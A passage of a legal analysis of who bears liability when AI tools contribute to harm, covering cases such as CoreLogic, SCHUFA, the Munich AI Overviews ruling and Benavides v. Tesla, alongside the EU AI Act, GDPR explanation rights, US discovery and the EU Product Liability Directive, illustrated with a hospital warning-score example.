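A vendor won the next major case, *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided on February 20, 2026. The case concerned software that landlords use to check applicants' criminal records. In 2016 Carmen Arroyo wanted a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE. The software returned "Record(s) Found", and the on-site manager told Arroyo that the application had failed.

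Months later she learned that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, and she got it dismissed. Mikhail moved in more than a year after the refusal. Arroyo settled with WinnResidential and sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, arguing that refusing people over criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

WinnResidential had set the criteria. A landlord using CrimSAFE chooses which types of offence count, whether charges count as well as convictions, and how far back to look, up to 99 years for convictions and seven for charges. The landlord also controls what its staff see. By default, each user gets the full record, but WinnResidential had changed the setting so that on-site staff learned only whether there was a match, because its executives feared that commissions would influence the staff's decisions. The report included an instruction to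 "verify the applicability of these records", but the leasing agent had no way to do so.

WinnResidential gave a different impression when Arroyo complained to Connecticut's human rights commission. It said it did not know "the exact details as to the denial of each applicant" because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. But its own managers could see the full records, which WinnResidential itself had kept from the staff who dealt with Arroyo.

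After a ten-day trial, the judge held that the Fair Housing Act did not cover a company like CoreLogic. The appeals court disagreed, since the Act applies to anyone who makes housing unavailable on a prohibited ground. But a plaintiff must also prove *proximate cause*, a connection between conduct and harm close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Under this Act, the harm must come at the first step after the defendant's conduct; foreseeability is not enough. Here the refusal was several steps away from anything CoreLogic did, because the landlord had to configure the product, choose who saw the report, decide whether to investigate and then refuse the application.

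Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which a biased person can be the legal cause of a decision that someone else formally made, as when a supervisor gets an employee fired by sending false complaints to the personnel department. The court replied that WinnResidential had applied its own policies and was not a mere conduit for CoreLogic's. The judges recorded the landlord's statement about trust among the facts but did not discuss it in their reasoning. The statement would have mattered more if the rule that excluded Mikhail had been CoreLogic's, but the landlord itself had chosen to count pending charges, however little it looked at the results.

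### What separates Workday from CoreLogic

The two cases differ partly because the employment statutes cover "any agent" of an employer, while the Fair Housing Act claim depended on who made the apartment unavailable. The Second Circuit did not consider whether CoreLogic was the landlord's agent. Mobley will also have to prove causation, but the harm Judge Lin described is easier to connect to the vendor. An applicant competes on unequal footing as soon as a biased tool gives him a low grade, before any recruiter acts. If a court instead described the harm as not getting the job, the recruiter's decision would come between the tool and the harm, as the landlord's did.

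The cases are also at different stages. CoreLogic won only after a trial established how landlords used its product, and it too had failed to get the claim about race and national origin thrown out before trial. Workday could still win in the same way if the evidence shows that recruiters ignored the grades.

The amount of discretion in the software probably explains most of the difference. CrimSAFE applied settings that a landlord could read and change, which makes it rather like Judge Lin's spreadsheet. CoreLogic did sort offences into categories, but nobody blamed that sorting for the rejection of Mikhail's application, so CoreLogic would probably have won before Judge Lin too. Mobley, however, alleges that Workday's tools learn whom to prefer from a company's existing employees, so no one at the company writes or can read the resulting criteria.

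Mobley would be less certain to win in the Second Circuit, even if everything he alleges is true. The employer switched the feature on, and a recruiter saw the word "low" and rejected him. Under the first-step rule, Workday might escape liability even though only Workday could have known how its tool arrived at the grade. The law makes a difference here, and the hospital in the running example is in the same position, because the vendor wrote the criteria and the nurse took the last step.

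CoreLogic's victory would still be of limited help to the vendor of a patient deterioration tool. In an ordinary negligence claim, an earlier wrongdoer usually remains liable if someone else's later carelessness was foreseeable, and the vendor can easily foresee that nurses will be less watchful when the tool raises no alert.

### A credit score as a decision

The EU Court of Justice had faced this middle case in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, decided on December 7, 2023. SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts and sells them to lenders. A woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her, and she asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

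The case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects or affects them similarly significantly. The court held that producing the score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

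The court's reasoning fits opaque systems closely. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank generally would not have one. SCHUFA would have one but would owe her no duty under Article 22. The court thought this would leave a gap in protection and let firms avoid the rule. In *CoreLogic* the deployer's final step relieved the vendor of liability, but SCHUFA could not rely on the bank's final step because the bank mostly followed the score.

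The judgment does not make SCHUFA liable for every bad loan decision. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises them or when the person explicitly consents, subject to safeguards such as human review. The Court of Justice left the German court to check whether national law provided a valid authorisation. The lender also remains responsible even if the scoring firm is responsible too.

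A patient could try to use the same argument about a warning score that nurses almost always follow. He would have to persuade a court that the absence of an alert is a decision about him. A refused loan is clearly an event, but when there is no alert, the ward staff may not be aware of having decided anything.

Some American plaintiffs avoid the question of who decided by relying on a statute about reports. Chang recounts that job applicants sued the hiring-software firm Eightfold in January 2026 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that gives people rights over the reports companies compile about them. Eightfold recommends candidates for recruiters to review. Liability under the Act depends on whether Eightfold compiled a report of the kind the law regulates, so the recruiter's freedom to disagree would be less of a defence.

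### Google's own words

In a German case about search summaries, Google both made and deployed the AI. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction over Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with its search results. According to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026), an overview had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. The injunction covers false claims about two publishers, and Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation.

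In LG München I (2026), the court treated Google's AI Overviews as the company's own content and held it directly liable for them. Google therefore could not use the protections that EU law gives to firms that host other people's material or operate search engines. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the reasons: the overviews use their own wording, they contain claims that appear in no source, and treating them as search results would leave the people they harm without a remedy.

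Google had also argued that users should check the results for themselves, but the court rejected this, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google says the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, and Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

Google was both vendor and deployer, so the court did not have to choose between the two. If a newspaper licensed a closed model from another firm and published the model's summaries, the point about wording would count against the newspaper, which presented the text as its own. Any claims the model made that appear in no source would count against its developer, since the newspaper could have prevented them only by checking each summary. The court did not say how to weigh these two considerations against each other.

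In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely accused a radio host. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Chang stresses that the journalist chose the prompt, read the answer and recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false, so he still decided what to believe. The publishers in Munich had no such protection, because Google showed the claims to the public and could not count on every reader to check them.

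### A jury divides the fault

American juries can hold a supervisor and a maker responsible for the same accident, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

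McGee settled with the victims. At the trial against Tesla, the victims' lawyers argued that the company had let Autopilot run on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to make drivers pay attention and had oversold the system. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he accepted that watching the road was his job. He also testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

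On August 1, 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and set compensatory damages at $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of these damages, so Tesla owed about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are separate from the division of fault, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

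McGee's 67% of the compensation corresponds to about $86 million. Because of the punitive damages, the vendor owed nearly three times that amount, although it had only a third of the fault. A vendor therefore cannot infer from the percentages alone that a careless supervisor will bear most of the cost.

McGee's position was similar to the nurse's. He did not know how Autopilot worked, but he could have looked at the road, just as the nurse could have examined the patient. The jury still held the maker partly responsible for designing and selling the product in a way that made inattention more likely. The 33% cannot be used to predict what a hospital's vendor would owe, because juries do not explain their percentages and a nurse with eight patients has a better excuse for not looking than a driver searching for his phone.

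### The test that the judgments suggest

The judgments are compatible with a rough test, under which a vendor is responsible for an outcome to the extent that its product supplied the assessment and the people who made the final decision mostly followed it. Chang calls this "decisional weight" and would treat a vendor as the employer's agent if recruiters almost never override its recommendations. A firm that only publishes a model's weights would not be an agent, because the employer that runs the model has delegated nothing to it.

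| Case | Who set the criteria | Who took the last step | Position of the vendor or maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mobley* | Workday's software, as alleged | Disputed | May be liable as an agent; undecided |
| *CoreLogic* | The landlord | The landlord | Not liable |
| *SCHUFA* | SCHUFA | The lender, nearly always following the score | Its score can count as the decision |
| Munich | Google | Google, by publishing | Directly liable; interim ruling |
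| *Benavides* | Tesla | The driver | 33% at fault |

The test is hard to apply because a person can agree with a tool without deferring to it. If a recruiter and a tool each judge 95% of applicants correctly, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of applicants (0.95² + 0.05²) even if the recruiter never looks at the tool's output. A court therefore cannot tell from 90% agreement whether the recruiter reviewed the applicants carefully or accepted the tool's output without checking it.

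The hospital's records would be still more ambiguous. At its chosen threshold, the tool raises about 23 alerts in every 1,000 cases, of which 20 are false. Suppose the nurses correctly dismiss those 20 and never question the tool in the 977 cases without an alert. The vendor could argue that the nurses make the decisions because they override 87% of its alerts, while the patient could argue that they follow the tool in 98% of all cases. Both figures would be accurate, but only the patient's covers the kind of reliance that harmed him, because the tool had raised no alert in his case. A court should therefore ask how often nurses examine patients the tool has not flagged.

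The test also makes a vendor's legal position depend on its customers' habits. The same score counts as a decision at a bank that always follows it but only as information at a bank that treats it as a minor factor, and the vendor may not know how each bank uses it. This is less unfair when the vendor can influence those habits. Lawyers in *Benavides* argued that Tesla could have done so by monitoring drivers more strictly. The vendor of an alert tool could likewise influence nurses by showing them how many deteriorating patients the tool misses.

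Vendors can also shift responsibility easily. The Second Circuit counted in CoreLogic's favour that its reports told landlords to verify the records, although the person who received Mikhail's report could not see those records. Any vendor can add such an instruction, or add settings that make the customer appear to have chosen the criteria. The hospital, for example, chose between two thresholds that the vendor had designed.

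Courts could limit this by holding a customer responsible for a setting only if it had the information to choose sensibly. WinnResidential could understand what counting pending charges meant without technical knowledge, and the hospital could understand its threshold. A menu of settings could not have shown the hospital that the tool was weak on surgical patients, although the hospital's own tests might have. On this approach, the hospital would be responsible for the threshold. It would share responsibility for using the tool on the surgical ward without testing it there with a vendor that knew or should have known of the weakness.

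A court needs to identify a single decision-maker mainly where a statute applies only to certain actors, as the American employment laws do. A patient suing for negligence can instead argue that the vendor, the hospital and the nurse each contributed to the same four-hour delay, and the jury can decide each one's percentage of fault.

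## What the law makes developers disclose and deployers oversee

A jury dividing fault between a hospital and its vendor needs to know what the vendor knew about the tool's weaknesses and how much of that it told the hospital. The EU's AI Act will require vendors to give deployers certain information before anyone is hurt. In the United States, a hospital gets mostly the information its contract provides for, and an injured patient can demand documents after suing.

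The Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is regulated products, or their safety components, that need an outside assessment before sale. The second is uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. A tool that warns of patients' decline is a medical device, so it would almost certainly belong to the product group. This matters to the patient because several of the Act's rights for individuals cover only the Annex III uses. The Act's "provider" is the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name, which in the running example is the vendor.

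### What the vendor must tell the hospital

The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 13 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. They must also cover risks to health and rights, required maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read the system's logs.

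The vendor must report performance on particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and must describe features that help to explain an output only "where applicable". A vendor whose tool has no such features can probably leave out that description.

If the vendor had found that its tool missed cases more often in surgical patients than in others, it would have to say so in the instructions. If the vendor had never checked, the hospital could argue that the weakness was foreseeable, because surgery itself changes a patient's pulse and temperature.

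Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The vendor can build in safeguards, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. The strictest rule, which has no equivalent for medical tools, applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

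The nurse in the example had no alert to disregard, so a safeguard for the deployer to carry out would have helped more, such as an instruction to examine any patient who feels unwell, whatever their score.

The Act lets public authorities examine the model, but neither article gives the hospital that power. Under Article 74, a national authority can obtain a vendor's documentation and data sets, and even its source code if tests and audits have not settled whether the system complies. The EU's AI Office can order firms to give it access to the systems it supervises, but medical devices are generally outside its remit. A hospital that distrusts its tool can report it to the national authority.

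### What the hospital must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and representative, so it would be partly responsible for blood pressures that nurses enter an hour late. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the vendor and the authority and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents to both immediately.

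The reporting duty could help the vendor and the authorities notice rare failures that look like one-offs to each hospital. But a hospital will report a failure only if it realises the tool played a part, and staff can easily fail to notice that an alert never came.

Article 26 does not require the hospital to test the tool on its own patients before launch. The hospital must monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use", so a hospital that followed sparse instructions might comply without ever checking how the tool performs on surgical patients. But the Act leaves deployers' other legal obligations in place, so a court hearing a negligence claim could still ask why the hospital skipped that check.

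The hospital must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months. Patients can often sue years after an injury, so a hospital that deletes its scores after six months might comply with the Act and still destroy the patient's best evidence.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. Because the duty covers only Annex III uses, a public hospital would have to assess software that ranks its job applicants, but not the tool that watches its patients. The assessment must also draw on the vendor's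 instructions, so a weakness that the vendor left out of them is likely to be missing from the assessment too.

### When the hospital becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the vendor's role if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Choosing between the vendor's two thresholds would not count as a substantial modification, because the vendor planned for that choice, but retraining the model on the hospital's own records might. If it did, the hospital would have to get the system assessed and take on the provider's other duties, and the original vendor would no longer be the provider.

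In exchange, the hospital would gain rights that an ordinary deployer lacks. The original vendor would have to disclose known limitations and failure modes, provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, and give "targeted technical access" for testing and validation. A careful hospital would want most of this even as an ordinary deployer.

These rights do not override trade secrets, and the developer owes none of this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a hospital used a general-purpose chatbot to rank patients by risk when the developer's terms clearly ruled that out, the hospital would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the developer's help.

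Article 25 also requires a vendor and the developer that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The Act therefore provides for access between a developer and a vendor, and between an old provider and a new one, while an ordinary deployer receives instructions for use.

### When these duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general starting date remains August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 113, which contains the new dates.

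| Rule | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | February 2, 2025; weaker wording since July 27, 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | August 2, 2026, on paper |
| Articles 13, 14, 25, 26 and 27 for Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 for medical devices and similar products | August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

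A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly. The relevant date is when that type and model was first sold. A private hospital could buy a tool in 2031 that the vendor first sold in July 2028, and if the design had not changed, neither the hospital nor the vendor would have the duties described above. The EU's medical device rules, which also require instructions, would still apply.

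This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave old tools unchanged. If retraining the model to fix its weakness on surgical patients counted as a significant design change, the vendor would have to meet every requirement for high-risk systems. To avoid this, the vendor might send hospitals a warning instead, or do nothing.

The vendor's duties could also shrink. By August 2, 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because product legislation already protects people equally well. Those articles include the vendor's duties under Articles 13 and 14, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

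The hospital must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 the Act has made clear that it need not guarantee they reach any particular level.

### What a person may learn about a decision

Under Article 86, people can ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of an Annex III system if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant might learn that the recruiter read only the applications that the software had graded "good" or better.

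It is less clear whether the employer must also explain why the software gave a low grade, which the employer may not know. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, argues that people must learn enough to challenge a decision effectively. That supports reading the law to require such an explanation, since an applicant can hardly dispute a grade without knowing what lowered it.

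Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, but probably nobody can rely on it yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6 does not classify the Annex III uses as high-risk until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for older systems also means that Article 86 will not apply to any system on the market by then unless the system changes significantly.

The GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained this phrase on February 27, 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court had already found that the firm broke the GDPR by not explaining the check, but the court enforcing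 that ruling did not know what the firm had to disclose.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complex mathematical formula or an algorithm is not enough (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*), because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

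The firm can't refuse simply by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know. The customer may therefore never see the algorithm, even if a judge does. According to Data Protection Hub's summary of the judgment, the review can take place in closed proceedings. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* reports that EU law was incompatible with an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would endanger a trade secret.

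The case did not settle what the phone company would have had to explain if the customer had asked it instead. The GDPR places the duty to explain on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and makes no exception for bought-in software. A company that makes automated decisions with a supplier's score is therefore probably bound to explain them itself, and should get a contractual promise of help from the supplier before it starts. If the supplier still refuses to help, the company could try black-box testing, changing one input at a time, such as income, and reporting which changes would have altered the result. This fits the judges' suggestion fairly well, but the company must be able to rerun the score, and changing one input alone can mislead when a model combines several.

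The person can also ask the supplier directly, as the customer did here. Under *SCHUFA*, a score counts as a decision when the supplier's customer draws strongly on it. If that firm treats the score as one factor among many and a human makes the decision, the law may not require either firm to explain the logic.

### Discovery in the United States

No general American statute gives a hospital the right to see how a commercial AI system works, or a patient the right to learn how one scored them. FDA guidance recommends, but does not require, that makers of some clinical software describe their data and tests. Some states, including Colorado, have passed laws requiring documentation for AI, so a deployer's legal position can differ by state. Where no such law applies, a hospital depends on what the vendor publishes or has agreed to provide.

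In discovery, each side of a lawsuit can demand relevant documents, data and testimony from the other and subpoena outsiders. This can go much further than the disclosure Article 13 requires. A court can order a firm to produce source code, training data and internal emails, often on condition that only lawyers and experts see them. But the claimant must usually first file a complaint plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss, which took Mobley about 17 months in his case against Workday.

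His case also shows how much a defendant can withhold. Maatman and colleagues report that on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated them and used the results. According to the law firm Houston Harbaugh, the plaintiffs had argued that privilege does not protect underlying facts, that data scientists wrote the code, and that regulation, not legal advice, dictated the tests. They also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by publicising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet".

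The order does not bind other courts, but it suggests that vendors can protect their tests by having lawyers direct them. A vendor may test more thoroughly if the results cannot be used against it. But sharing a privileged document with an outsider usually ends the privilege, so the vendor has a reason not to show deployers what it found. Article 13 avoids part of this problem by requiring vendors to disclose *known* circumstances that affect accuracy, whoever ran the tests that revealed them. American law also limits this secrecy somewhat, because a firm that relies on privileged tests in its defence generally has to disclose them.

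The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. A party must produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract gives customers ownership of their content. The plaintiffs could instead subpoena the employers, as Workday had suggested, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). Comparing all the employers that had switched on a disputed feature with all those that had not would take about 600 subpoenas. A well-chosen sample would probably be enough, but each employer could resist its subpoena.

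### What the hospital and the patient could obtain

Suppose first that the hospital is in the EU and the high-risk rules apply to its tool. The hospital would have its own logs and would get instructions that include the tool's accuracy and any known weakness on surgical patients. It would have no right to the model's internals, and unless the tool included a feature that explains its scores, nobody would have to tell the hospital why this patient's score stayed low.

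The patient in the EU would get less. He could use the GDPR to ask for the personal data the hospital holds on him, including his scores if it still had them. To learn the system's logic, he would have to show that the absence of an alert was an automated decision, even though a nurse could have examined him anyway. Article 86 of the AI Act and the duty to tell people that an AI system is involved cover only Annex III uses, which include emergency patient triage. He could argue that this covers ranking ward patients by urgency, but a court would probably limit it to emergency care. If he sued over a defective product, a court might order further disclosure.

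An American hospital could get the same information from the start by bargaining for it. The hospital in the example accepted a licence with no access to internals, so it would have the vendor's documentation, its own results and anything state law added. The American patient might get his scores with his medical records. If he sued, he could demand records of the hospital's silent test, the minutes of the meeting where the threshold was chosen, and the vendor's reports of failures elsewhere.

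| What they want to know | EU hospital | EU patient | US hospital | US patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses | In the instructions | Through a lawsuit | If published or promised | Discovery |
| The scores that night | Own logs | Data request, if kept | Own records | Records or discovery |
| Why the score was low | Only if the tool explains itself | Probably not | Only if the contract provides it | Whatever experts can work out |
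| Failures at other hospitals | If the vendor treats them as a known risk | Through a lawsuit | If the contract provides it | Discovery |
| The vendor's own tests | Key results, in the instructions | Through a lawsuit | If the contract provides it | Discovery, unless privileged |

Under the reasoning in *Mobley*, the American patient would have difficulty with the last two rows. If the vendor's contracts said that the hospitals owned the patient records, he might have to request records from each hospital separately to prove a pattern of failures. If the hospital's lawyers had directed the silent test, the hospital could also claim that the results were privileged. Discovery is expensive too. A lawyer might finance it for a patient with permanent kidney damage, but probably not for one who spent two extra days in hospital.

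## Laws that assign liability without inspection

Disclosure rules give a hospital and its patients some information about a tool, but rarely the reason for a particular low score. A legislature can also decide in advance who is liable, accepting that nobody may ever find the reason. The European Union has done this for makers of defective products. American states mostly rely on older rules, though Colorado has added a narrow one for discrimination.

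### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product harms a person. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software. Its definition of a product includes software, which according to the recitals covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's machines or in the cloud. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

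The Directive will apply to products first sold or used in the EU from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, though Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new Directive. If a hospital bought its tool in 2024 and the vendor has barely changed it, an injured patient may still have to argue that software is a product.

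The vendor in the running example is a manufacturer because it makes the finished tool. The developer of the underlying model is also liable if the model is a defective component that made the tool defective. If the vendor is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the vendor's authorised representative in the EU. None of these firms can limit its liability to him by contract.

Someone else's carelessness also does not reduce the vendor's liability to the patient. If a defective tool and a careless nurse together caused €1 million of harm, the vendor owes the patient the full €1 million and can then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. Only the patient's own fault, or that of someone he is responsible for, can reduce the sum.

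### When a hospital becomes the manufacturer

A hospital that only uses a tool is not liable under the Directive. It becomes a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, or puts its name on someone else's tool and so presents itself as the maker. It also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a tool outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service.

Product safety rules determine what counts as a substantial modification. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk. The hospital's choice of the higher alert threshold fails the first condition, because the vendor offered that setting. Connecting the tool to a wearable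 sensor that the vendor had never considered might meet both conditions.

It is less clear whether a hospital becomes a manufacturer by retraining the model on its own records. If the vendor consents, the change stays within the vendor's control and the vendor remains liable. A hospital can hardly retrain a closed model without the vendor's help, so few hospitals are likely to become manufacturers this way.

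A hospital that modified a tool on its own could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not changed. This would be hard to prove for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight.

A hospital faces strict liability for a tool it builds but, under EU law, not for one it buys. This might lead a cautious hospital to buy a closed tool even if its own staff could build one they understood better.

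### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose".

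That last circumstance fits a tool that warns of decline, but it does not settle whether the tool is defective. The vendor could point to documents stating that the tool misses three-quarters of deteriorations at the higher threshold, and argue that nobody was entitled to expect more. The patient could answer that he never saw those documents and that a hospital warning tool ought to catch more than a quarter of cases. He could not rely only on the existence of a better tool, since under the Directive this alone does not make a product defective.

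The patient's best argument is probably that the tool fails surgical patients unusually often. Mondaq's *Defective by design* recounts *Boston Scientific* (2015), in which the EU Court of Justice held that a pacemaker or implantable defibrillator from a product group with an unusually high failure rate could be defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. By analogy, the patient might rely on the tool's failure rate among surgical patients without explaining his own score. The analogy is imperfect, because pacemakers, unlike warning scores, are supposed to work nearly every time.

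### Disclosure and the presumptions

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once he has shown that his claim is plausible, Article 9 lets him ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form. The vendor can seek evidence from the patient in the same way.

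Under Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts can order only the parties to a claim to disclose evidence. A patient who sues only the vendor of an AI system must therefore use national rules to get the hospital ward's logs and the results of its silent test, in which the system ran without affecting care, or ask for their own personal data. The patient normally has three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and the liable firm, but the hospital may have deleted its logs by then.

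Article 10 then lists the conditions under which a court must presume what he cannot prove.

| What the court presumes | What the patient must establish | How this fits the ward |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The vendor failed to disclose relevant evidence | Applies only if the vendor holds back |
| A defect | The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Possible under medical device rules; most AI Act duties for such tools start in 2028 |
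| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the harm | Weak, because a sound score also misses patients |
| A causal link | The tool is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Strong once he has established the defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or link is likely | Probably his best chance |

The last row matters most for opaque systems. It requires that the claimant still face excessive difficulty in proving the case after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. According to the recitals, a claimant suing over an AI system does not have to explain the system's characteristics or how they make proof harder. The claimant must also show, however, that the defect or the causal link is *likely*.

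How much the presumption helps depends on the country. Irish civil courts already decide whether a fact is more likely than not, so a rule that requires only likelihood may add little there. German judges must normally be convinced that a fact is true, so the presumption is more valuable in Germany.

The vendor can rebut any of the presumptions, possibly with statistics. Suppose its tests show that at the higher threshold the tool catches 24% of deteriorations on other wards but only 6% on surgical wards, which a court might well call a defect. Of 100 surgical patients who deteriorate, the tool would miss 94, but it would still miss 76 if it worked as well on surgical wards as on the others. The weakness would therefore account for only 18 of the 94 misses, or 19%. The vendor could argue that a tool without the weakness would probably have missed this patient too.

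Nobody can say whether he was one of the 18, because nobody can explain his score. If the court accepts the vendor's statistics as a rebuttal, he loses despite proving a defect. He could avoid this by persuading the court that a tool that misses three-quarters of deteriorations anywhere is defective, but that is much harder to prove. The hospital's choice of threshold also affects his claim against the vendor, because the weakness makes less difference when a sound tool would catch fewer cases.

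### What the vendor can still argue

A manufacturer is usually not liable for a defect that probably arose after it sold the product. It cannot use that defence if the defect came from software or updates within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This reduces the incentive to leave a known fault unfixed, which was a concern about the English approach to updates.

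Under the development risk defence, the vendor can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is objective, so a firm cannot rely on its own failure to look. In the earlier example of a failure that affects one patient in 10,000, the defence might succeed on the day of sale. It would weaken over time if the vendor kept control of the tool, since the vendor could have pooled reports from all the hospitals using it.

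The model's developer has a further defence if the defect comes from the vendor's design or instructions. For example, a sound general-purpose model might fail because the vendor gave it the wrong blood-pressure readings.

### Harm outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Gibson Dunn lists pure economic loss (financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or property damage), privacy infringements and discrimination among the harms the Directive does not cover.

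Several of the people in the judgments discussed earlier would therefore get nothing under the Directive. A job applicant rejected by biased software loses a chance of a salary, and a borrower refused by a bank because of a score loses a loan. The Directive helps the patient because his kidney failure is a physical injury.

### Which states have adopted it

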